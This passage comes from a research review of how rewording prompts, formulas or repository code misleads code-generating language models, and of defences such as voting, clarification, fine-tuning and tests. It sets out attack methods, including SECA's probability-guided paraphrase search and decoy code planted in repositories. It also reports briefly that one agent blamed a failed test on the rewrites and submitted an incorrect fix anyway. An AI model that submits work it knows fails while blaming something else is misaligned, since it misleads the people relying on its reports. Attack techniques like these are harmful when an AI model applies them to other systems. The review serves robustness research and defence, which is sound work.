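| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94.6% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 79.2% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 54.5% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 52.0% | −3.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 47.7% | 73.5% |
| WizardCoder 15B | 16.8% | 18.4% |

Some of these percentages describe small changes. GPT-4o, for example, had lost only 2.5 points on HumanEval and regained 1.6 of them. On MBPP, the warning made CodeLlama slightly worse.

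Phind did better on prompts containing both the misleading lines and the warning than on the original prompts. The warning may therefore improve answers in general, as a note about typos did for Qwen on unedited problems. Adding the warning to unaltered prompts would check this, but Hossen and Hei report no such test.

The warning adds only a few dozen words to each prompt. It offers no obvious protection against meaning-preserving rewrites, since a rewrite such as x + b = a^b + b contains nothing false for the model to ignore. An attacker who can edit the docstring can also put the bad advice there, and the warning tells the model to follow the docstring.

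### Cleaning up the prompt

A language model can also restate the prompt more cleanly before the code generator uses it, but a weak model can do more harm this way than the edits it is meant to fix. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, tested CodeLlama 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on prompts with typos and missing letters, or with missing prepositions. They used only prompts where these edits had lowered the pass rate by at least 30 points, and had each model clean up the text several times before writing the program.

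Cleaning up the prompts lowered pass@1 further in six of the eight comparisons. Qwen's pass@1 fell from 30.0% to 1.4% on HumanEval prompts with typos and missing letters, but rose from 19.0% to 44.4% on MBPP prompts with the same kind of damage. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that the meaning is more likely to change in HumanEval's longer descriptions, and that CodeLlama did badly because its developers hadn't trained this version to follow instructions.

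Restating a prompt can help when the models are stronger and the prompt is undamaged. In *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, Akhond and Uddin (2025) had models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder restate benchmark tasks in several ways, such as by paraphrasing them or breaking them into steps. This improved accuracy by up to 17%. One task required a set of strings, but the program written from the original description returned a list and failed. The restated description emphasised the set more, and the new program returned a set.

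Each restatement requires at least one more request to a model. Akhond and Uddin also used a neural network to reject versions whose similarity to the original was below 0.8, but a high similarity score doesn't guarantee the same meaning. Restating a prompt can't recover a requirement that an attacker deleted, and a faithful restatement will keep any false advice.

### Comparing several programs

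An attacker may have found only one wording that fails, so a defender can generate programs from other wordings and compare their outputs. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, tried this on HumanEval. They had GPT-4 paraphrase each description and write a program from the original and each paraphrase, then ran all the programs on the same 20 or so inputs. They flagged the original program as wrong if more than half of the programs from paraphrases gave a different output from it on any input.

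GPT-4 wrote 140 correct programs and 24 wrong ones. With five prompts per task, the method flagged 18 of the wrong programs and 12 of the correct ones. If a developer discarded the flagged programs, 95.5% of the rest would be correct, compared with 85.4% of the full set. The paper gives the figure after filtering as 89.0%, but that is the share of programs the method classified correctly. Using seven prompts caught no more errors and raised false alarms from 12 to 16.

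A defender can also generate many programs from a single prompt and choose one that behaves in the most common way. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) generated 50 programs per task with Gemini 3 models and ran them on up to 50 inputs. They grouped programs with identical outputs and took one from the largest group.

Voting among 50 programs gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a pass rate of about 92% to 93% on HumanEval+. Using the first valid Python program of the 50 gave 90.9%, so voting added less than two points. On MBPP+, Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.2% with a single program at temperature 0, but 91.8% and 91.0% with voting at its medium and high reasoning settings.

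The choice of inputs mattered more than the voting rule. Inputs generated by a model to cover different cases gave pass rates up to 11.3 points higher than random inputs or the examples in the prompt, while three voting rules gave almost the same results. The method is slow, since generating the programs took 90 to 700 seconds per task and running them took another 10 to 30 seconds.

Voting works best when "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse" (*UCoder*, 2025). Formula rewrites can violate this assumption, because every program that copies x + b = a^b + b too literally makes the same mistake. Suppose each program has a 40% chance of being right and the defender takes the most common answer from five programs. If wrong programs never agree with each other, the vote is right about 66% of the time. If they all make the same mistake, it is right only 32% of the time, which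 is worse than using a single program.

Paraphrasing a prompt reduces the risk from attacks on its wording, but if the attacker has rewritten a formula, the paraphrase has to change the formula too. Paraphrasing offers little protection against false advice or missing requirements, because every faithful paraphrase will have the same fault.

Disagreement between programs is still a useful warning. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) uses it to calculate a confidence score, which could help a service decide when to withhold a program.

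### Asking the user

*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes ClarifyGPT, a system that generates several programs for each request. If the programs are inconsistent with each other, it treats the request as ambiguous and asks the user for clarification. This raised GPT-4's score on a hand-checked part of MBPP from 70.96% to 80.80%.

Without such a system, models ask too few clarifying questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems. The model could write a program or ask a question, and it received the missing information if it asked the right question.

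The problem descriptions had an average of 1.6 gaps, but GPT-5 asked only 0.70 questions per problem. It solved 41.1% of the problems, compared with 52.5% when it had the full descriptions. Across all the models, the solve rate was 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points lower than with full descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22 questions per problem, but many weren't about the missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't ask more questions with extended reasoning (0.24 per problem) than without it (0.29).

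Some of these failures occurred even though the prompt was still clear. In one problem, Fang and colleagues deleted an example, but the description still asked for the "shortest palindrome" that begins with a given text. That was enough information to solve the problem, but the model wrote a program that produced a longer palindrome.

Clarifying questions take up the user's time, and an automated pipeline may have nobody to answer them. They are most useful against attacks that remove a requirement. A meaning-preserving rewrite leaves the task as clear as before, so a model that asks only about real ambiguities has no reason to ask.

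### Training on varied wordings

Developers can also train a model on reworded prompts. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, trained small open models on about 30,000 programming tasks, either in their original wording or with typos, synonyms and other edits. These are the average results on HumanEval:

| Further training | pass@1, original prompts | pass@1, edited prompts | Relative drop |
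|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Tasks in their original wording | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Edited tasks | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Almost all of the improvement came from ordinary training. Training on edited tasks instead raised the score on edited prompts by only half a point and lowered the score on original prompts by one point. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model in the test, did worse on edited prompts after training on edited tasks (42.4%) than after ordinary training (45.2%). Training on rephrased sentences alone did not make models significantly more robust than ordinary training did.

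Liu, Yang and colleagues tried a method that needs fewer resources, changing part of a single layer of the model using one pair of original and edited prompts. On HumanEval prompts with typos and missing letters, the method raised CodeLlama's pass@1 from 22.0% to 30.4%, still far below the 60.0% the model scored on the same prompts before the edits. Across 20 kinds of edit, the method recovered an average of 30% of the lost performance, but only 16% for rephrased sentences.

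Both methods require access to the model's parameters, which customers of a commercial service usually don't have. Neither study trained or tested models on formula rewrites or false advice, so the results give no reason to expect protection against them.

### Running tests

A test with a known answer can catch a wrong program whatever caused the mistake. For b = 2, GPT-4o's program for x + b = a^b + b returns 18 instead of 16, so a single test would expose the error. Wu and colleagues found that tests also help coding agents recover from bad advice.

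The main limitation of testing generated programs is that someone has to know the correct outputs. A model that works them out from the rewritten prompt may repeat the mistake it made in the program. Running a program without known outputs reveals little more than crashes, and Wang and Zhu found that GPT-4's wrong programs on HumanEval ran normally but returned wrong results.

When a prompt contains a formula, the defender can check the program's answer by substituting it into the formula and comparing the two sides, though Sarker and colleagues didn't try this. For example, GPT-4's program for a × x + a + b = a returned x = −2 when a was 2 and b was 6. With those values, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2, so the answer is wrong.

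This check doesn't require the defender to simplify the formula or know the original, so it should work even if the attacker used an unfamiliar identity, as long as the comparison allows for rounding. But it can't show whether a program has missed some solutions, and it doesn't apply directly when the program has to integrate the formula.

When a request is in plain English, the defender has no formula to check the program against, so someone who knows what the program should do has to write tests. An attacker who can edit both the tests and the description can make a wrong program pass.

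## How these attacks compare with other adversarial attacks on language models

Researchers rewrote sentences and programs to make neural networks fail years before anyone tried the same with formulas. These attacks differ in what the attacker changes, how they preserve its meaning, what they know about the model, and what counts as success.

### From images to sentences to programs

Adversarial attacks began with image recognition. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites work from 2014 and 2015 in which changes too small for a person to see caused networks to mislabel pictures. An attacker who keeps every pixel close to its original value can be almost certain that the picture still shows the same thing, but words can't be changed by such small amounts.

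In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a network to rewrite a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical pattern, such as a question or a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause. The training data came from a collection of more than 50 million paraphrases, made by translating the Czech half of a Czech–English text collection into English.

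They attacked one classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another that judged how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. For each sentence, they tried ten patterns drawn at random from the twenty most common, without using feedback from the classifier. A sentence counted as broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong.

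The attack broke 41.8% of the review sentences and 33.8% of the sentence pairs. Ten ordinary back-translations, which mostly replace words and leave the grammar alone, broke about 20% in each task. One successful attack turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

Some successful paraphrases lost part of the original meaning. One dropped "moody, heartbreaking" from the start of a review. When people labelled 100 successful paraphrases from each task, their labels matched the original labels about 77% of the time. At that rate, valid paraphrases changed the model's prediction for roughly a third of the review sentences.

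Programs are easier to rewrite safely. An attacker can rename a variable everywhere it occurs, or add code that never runs, without changing what the program does. In 2021, Srikant and colleagues used such edits to attack a small neural network that predicts a function's name from its body. Their method uses the network's parameters to calculate where to make the edits and which words to insert.

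Zhang and colleagues tested whether these altered programs, each changed in at most five places, also work against models much larger than the small network, which had 48 million parameters. The larger models had to choose each function's name from a list of 500. Of the functions that each model had named correctly before the edits, GPT-3.5 got 29.5% wrong afterwards, Claude 2 got 23.0% and GPT-4 got 21.0%, compared with 44.8% for the small network.

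An attacker can therefore prepare the edits on a model that takes little compute to run and use them against one whose parameters are secret. The experiment didn't compare these edits with random ones, so it is less clear that the calculation helps. Sarker and colleagues' test of formula rewrites on other models also lacks this comparison.

Ordinary instability may also explain part of GPT-4's 21% error rate on altered functions. When Zhang and colleagues added defensive instructions to the prompt, GPT-4 misnamed 5% to 8% of the unaltered functions it had previously named correctly. The best instructions, which GPT-4 wrote itself, reduced its errors on altered functions to about 4%. That is no higher than its error rate on unaltered functions with the same instructions, so the attack no longer had a measurable effect.

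### Metamorphic testing

Software testers often have to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. Metamorphic testing gets around this by running the program on related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, sin(x) and sin(π − x) are always equal, so a program that returns different values for them has a fault, even if nobody knows which value is wrong.

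T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing in 1998. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which Chen co-authored, surveys 93 studies that combine the method with language models. It lists relations that a tester can check, including that equivalent prompts should produce equivalent code.

For a code generator, the original input might be a prompt containing x = a^b, and the related input the same prompt with x + b = a^b + b. The programs generated from the two prompts should return the same results. Because this test doesn't need a correct program for reference, Wang and Zhu could use it as a defence when none was available. But the test won't detect a mistake that both programs make.

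A prompt edit can also be a useful test when it should change the program's output. For example, changing 9.8 to 19.6 in a prompt about gravity should double the force that the program computes. This edit changes the task, so it can't count as an attack, but it would expose a model that writes a memorized program and ignores the number in the prompt.

Metamorphic testing was designed for programs that give the same output every time, so applying it to a code generator also requires repeated runs.

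Whether two inputs are equivalent also depends on what the tester checks. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a model that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. A model that gave star ratings would be right to rate the second higher. Similarly, two descriptions of a sorting task may be equivalent if the tests check only the order of the numbers, but not if the tests also check how the program handles ties between records.

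### Renamed variables and changed problems

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* uses both edits that keep a problem's answer and edits that change it. Its method, GAP, starts from 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. It adds five versions of each problem, four with renamed variables and one with a different setting and answer, for a total of 6,306 problems including the originals.

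One problem is about a buoy with radius r and height h. Some renamed versions call these quantities "radius" and "altitude", "monument" and "daybreak", or strings of random letters. Others use misleading names, such as "surfacearea" for the volume. In the changed problem, one cone replaces two, and the ratio of height to radius in the answer goes from about 0.89 to 1.55, but the same steps solve it.

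Eighteen models tried every version once. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Original | Random letters | Misleading names | Changed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.9% | 72.8% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 55.9% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 49.5% | 38.6% |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | 40.4% | 38.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4% | 21.7% | 13.8% |
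| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

The paper's text reports a median drop of 2.1 points for renaming and 10.3 for changed problems. But its results for individual models imply somewhat larger medians of about 3 points for each kind of unhelpful name and 12 for changed problems.

Only the renamed versions preserve the original meaning, although the paper calls all five versions mathematically equivalent. Most of the harm from changing the problem probably comes from making it harder. A language model compared each changed problem with its original and judged 537 of them to be equally difficult. On those, accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 points for the most harmful kind of renaming. The average drop across all the changed problems was about 10 points, so it must have been around 17 on the other changed problems.

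The paper also reports how many problems a model solved in the original version but missed in another. When the problems used clear names such as "radius", models missed 30% of those they had solved in the original version. Their average accuracy fell by less than one point, so almost as many problems must have gone from wrong to right. Each model tried each version only once, so much of that 30% is probably due to chance.

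Renaming may still affect newer models. On a sample of 100 problems, renaming to random letters lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy from 58.8% to 47.1%. The other three kinds of renaming had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. With four comparisons on such a small sample, one significant result is only weak evidence.

GAP suggests that renaming variables lowers most models' scores on hard mathematics by a few points. This result is useful for judging formula rewrites because Sarker and colleagues' rules also allow renaming a variable.

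### Searching for a paraphrase that fails

The GAP versions are the same for every model. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the wording most likely to mislead a particular model. It aims for natural questions with unchanged meanings and criticizes earlier attacks for breaking one of those conditions. Given the question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", some attacks insert gibberish, some tell the model to answer falsely, and some change the equation to 24 = 3p. An acceptable attack would be "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

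They state the search as an optimization problem:

maximize log P(y* | x), where x means the same as x₀ and reads naturally

Here x₀ is the original question, x is the reworded one, and y* is the letter of the most probable wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The search works as follows:

1. A small language model writes several rewordings of the question.
2. The attacker measures how probable each one makes the wrong letter, and keeps those that beat the best wording so far.
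3. A stronger language model, which has the correct answer, rejects any that changed the meaning.
4. The attacker starts again from the best remaining wordings.

For most models, the search stopped improving within 30 rounds. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters but does need its token probabilities, so a black-box attacker who sees only the text of an answer can't run the search.

The test used 347 questions from MMLU, a collection covering many school and university subjects. All the target models favoured the correct answer to each question in its original wording. An attack succeeded if at least one of 30 tries produced a wrong answer with a false or unfaithful explanation. The table also includes GCG, an older attack that uses the model's parameters to find a string of nonsense to add to the prompt:

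| Model | Original question | Searched paraphrase | Added nonsense (GCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 0.6% |

The column for the original question is a control that shows how often each model failed over repeated runs without an attack. Llama 3 8B failed at least once on 63.5% of the questions, so the search added about 18 points to reach about 81%. It added about 27 points for Qwen. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano usually failed on fewer than 10% of the original questions, and the search added at least 20 points in most subjects. Liang and colleagues left reasoning models for future work.

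The check on meaning is the weak point. The paper reports an equivalence error of zero for these attacks, but it measured this with the same model that had filtered the rewordings. When two people judged a sample, they agreed with only 77% and 68% of the rewordings the model had accepted. If the same proportions hold for the successful attacks on Qwen, valid rewordings succeeded on about 25% to 29% of the questions, which is still well above the 10% for the original wording.

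This search would take much more computation against a code generator. On a multiple-choice question, the attacker can raise the probability of one wrong letter, but a coding task can have countless wrong programs, so the attacker would have to generate programs from each wording and test them. Reliably telling a 90% pass rate from an 80% one takes about 200 programs per wording, although an attacker could generate fewer programs overall by dropping unpromising wordings early.

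### Rewriting the code around a bug

An attacker can also rewrite the code that a coding agent reads. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) altered the repositories but left the bug reports and feature requests unchanged, so their results concern how sensitive agents are to changes in the code, not in the wording of a prompt.

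The attacks used 14 kinds of rewrite. Some resemble ordinary tidying, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and negating its condition. Others look odd, such as splitting a piece of text in two or adding code that never runs. Two kinds put terms from the bug report into unused text or methods as decoys, so that an agent searching for those terms also finds dead code.

For each altered repository, a program chose three kinds of rewrite at random and applied them to a random selection of files, which always included the files that the correct fix had to change. The program didn't use feedback from the agents to choose more harmful edits.

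Keeping a program's behaviour the same is harder in a large project than in a single function. For example, a + b equals b + a when both are numbers, but not usually when both are text, because + then joins them in order. The software therefore swaps the two sides only if it can determine that both have a safe type. Mahmud and colleagues applied each kind of rewrite wherever they could in three projects with about 43,000 tests, and no test result changed. They also ran each task's own tests on every altered repository before giving it to an agent.

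The experiment used 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, with four models in two agent frameworks (the software that lets a model read files and run commands). Each agent attempted every task 20 times in the original repository and once in each of 20 altered ones, making 17,280 runs in total. The 20 runs on the original repository are a control for variation between repeated runs.

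The tests covered 16 configurations, combining two frameworks, four models and two benchmarks. The share of tasks solved fell in 13 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 6. The largest drop, 6.7 percentage points, was for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro in the simpler framework, mini-SWE-agent.

The rewrites increased token use more consistently. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, token use rose in all eight configurations, by up to 23.0%, while the number of steps rose by no more than 9.9%. The agents usually read more text at each step.

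The models' ranking by size of drop changed with the framework. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6 27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest drop of any model. In OpenCode, which has more tools and can pass work to sub-agents, it lost 5.2 points, the largest drop. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop of any model in mini-SWE-agent but the smallest of the four in OpenCode.

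Chance may explain some of this reshuffling. Each drop on SWE-bench Verified is the difference between the success rates of two sets of 560 runs. At a success rate of about 85%, the standard error of that difference could be as high as 2 percentage points. Many of the differences between models are no larger than that.

Mahmud and colleagues also argue that the harm is concentrated in particular combinations of task, model and framework. Three tasks account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop. But only 14 of the 432 combinations changed significantly on their own, and chance alone could produce about that many.

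The agents' records show how harmless code can mislead them. When Claude Opus 4.5 searched one project for a word from the bug report, the planted text sidetracked it. In another project, Kimi K2.5 wrote an incorrect fix, blamed the failed test on a piece of text that the rewrites had split, and submitted the fix anyway. MiniMax M2.5 found the rewrites in a project's history and undid them before making its own changes.

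### What carries over to prompt rewrites

The table compares the attacks on the four points:

| Attack | What changes | How the meaning stays the same | What the attacker uses | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula rewrites | A formula in the prompt | Rules of algebra | Prompts and outputs | The program doesn't match the reference solution |
| Controlled paraphrases | The grammar of a sentence | An automatic filter, with people checking a sample | No feedback from the model | At least one of ten paraphrases gets a wrong label |
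| Program rewrites | Names and dead code in a function | Rules for editing code | The parameters of a smaller model | The model picks the wrong function name |
| GAP renaming | Variable names in a mathematics problem | Consistent replacement | No feedback from the model | The model's solution is wrong |
| Searched paraphrases | The wording of a question | A second language model | The target's token probabilities | At least one of 30 answers is wrong, with a bad explanation |
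| Repository rewrites | The code around a bug | Rules for editing code, plus tests | The bug report and the location of the fix | The agent solves fewer tasks |

(Other research aims to make code generators write insecure programs instead of wrong ones.)

Success rates from different rows aren't comparable. The 80.3% for Llama 3 3B counts any failure in 30 tries, while the 6.7 points for Claude Opus 4.5 is a drop in an average. A single wrong answer also matters less for a coding agent, which can run tests and try again, than for a classifier that answers once.

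The methods for preserving meaning carry over better. Fixed rules work for code as well as for formulas, but people still have to check reworded English. Iyyer and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both found that roughly a quarter of the apparently valid paraphrases they checked had changed the meaning or the answer. One of Liang and colleagues' two judges put the share at almost a third.

Studies of prompt rewrites could also copy the way Mahmud and colleagues divided up their runs. Suppose an experimenter can afford R runs and uses K of them on each rewritten version. The variance of the estimated average success rate is

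(K × σ² + ν) / R

where σ² is the variance in the chance of success between versions, and ν is the average variance between runs of the same version. For a fixed R, this is smallest when K = 1, so the experimenter should use every run on a new version.

If a model always succeeds on half of all rewrites and always fails on the other half, testing 20 rewrites five times each estimates its average failure rate with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Testing 100 rewrites once each reduces that to 5 points. Sarker and colleagues ran each rewritten prompt five times, so they could have estimated the average more precisely with the same number of runs by testing more formulas fewer times each. An attacker who wants one wording that reliably makes the model fail still has to test the same wording repeatedly.

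The 6.7-point drop is a poor guide to the effect of prompt rewrites. The repository rewrites were random, and an attacker who chose the most harmful ones could do more damage, as happened with formula rewrites on GPT-3.5. But a model that is sensitive to changes in code may not be sensitive to changes in prompts. Chen, Yang and colleagues found clear drops only when they altered the code.

An agent can also sometimes restore the original code from the project's history, but a prompt usually comes with no earlier version of its formula.
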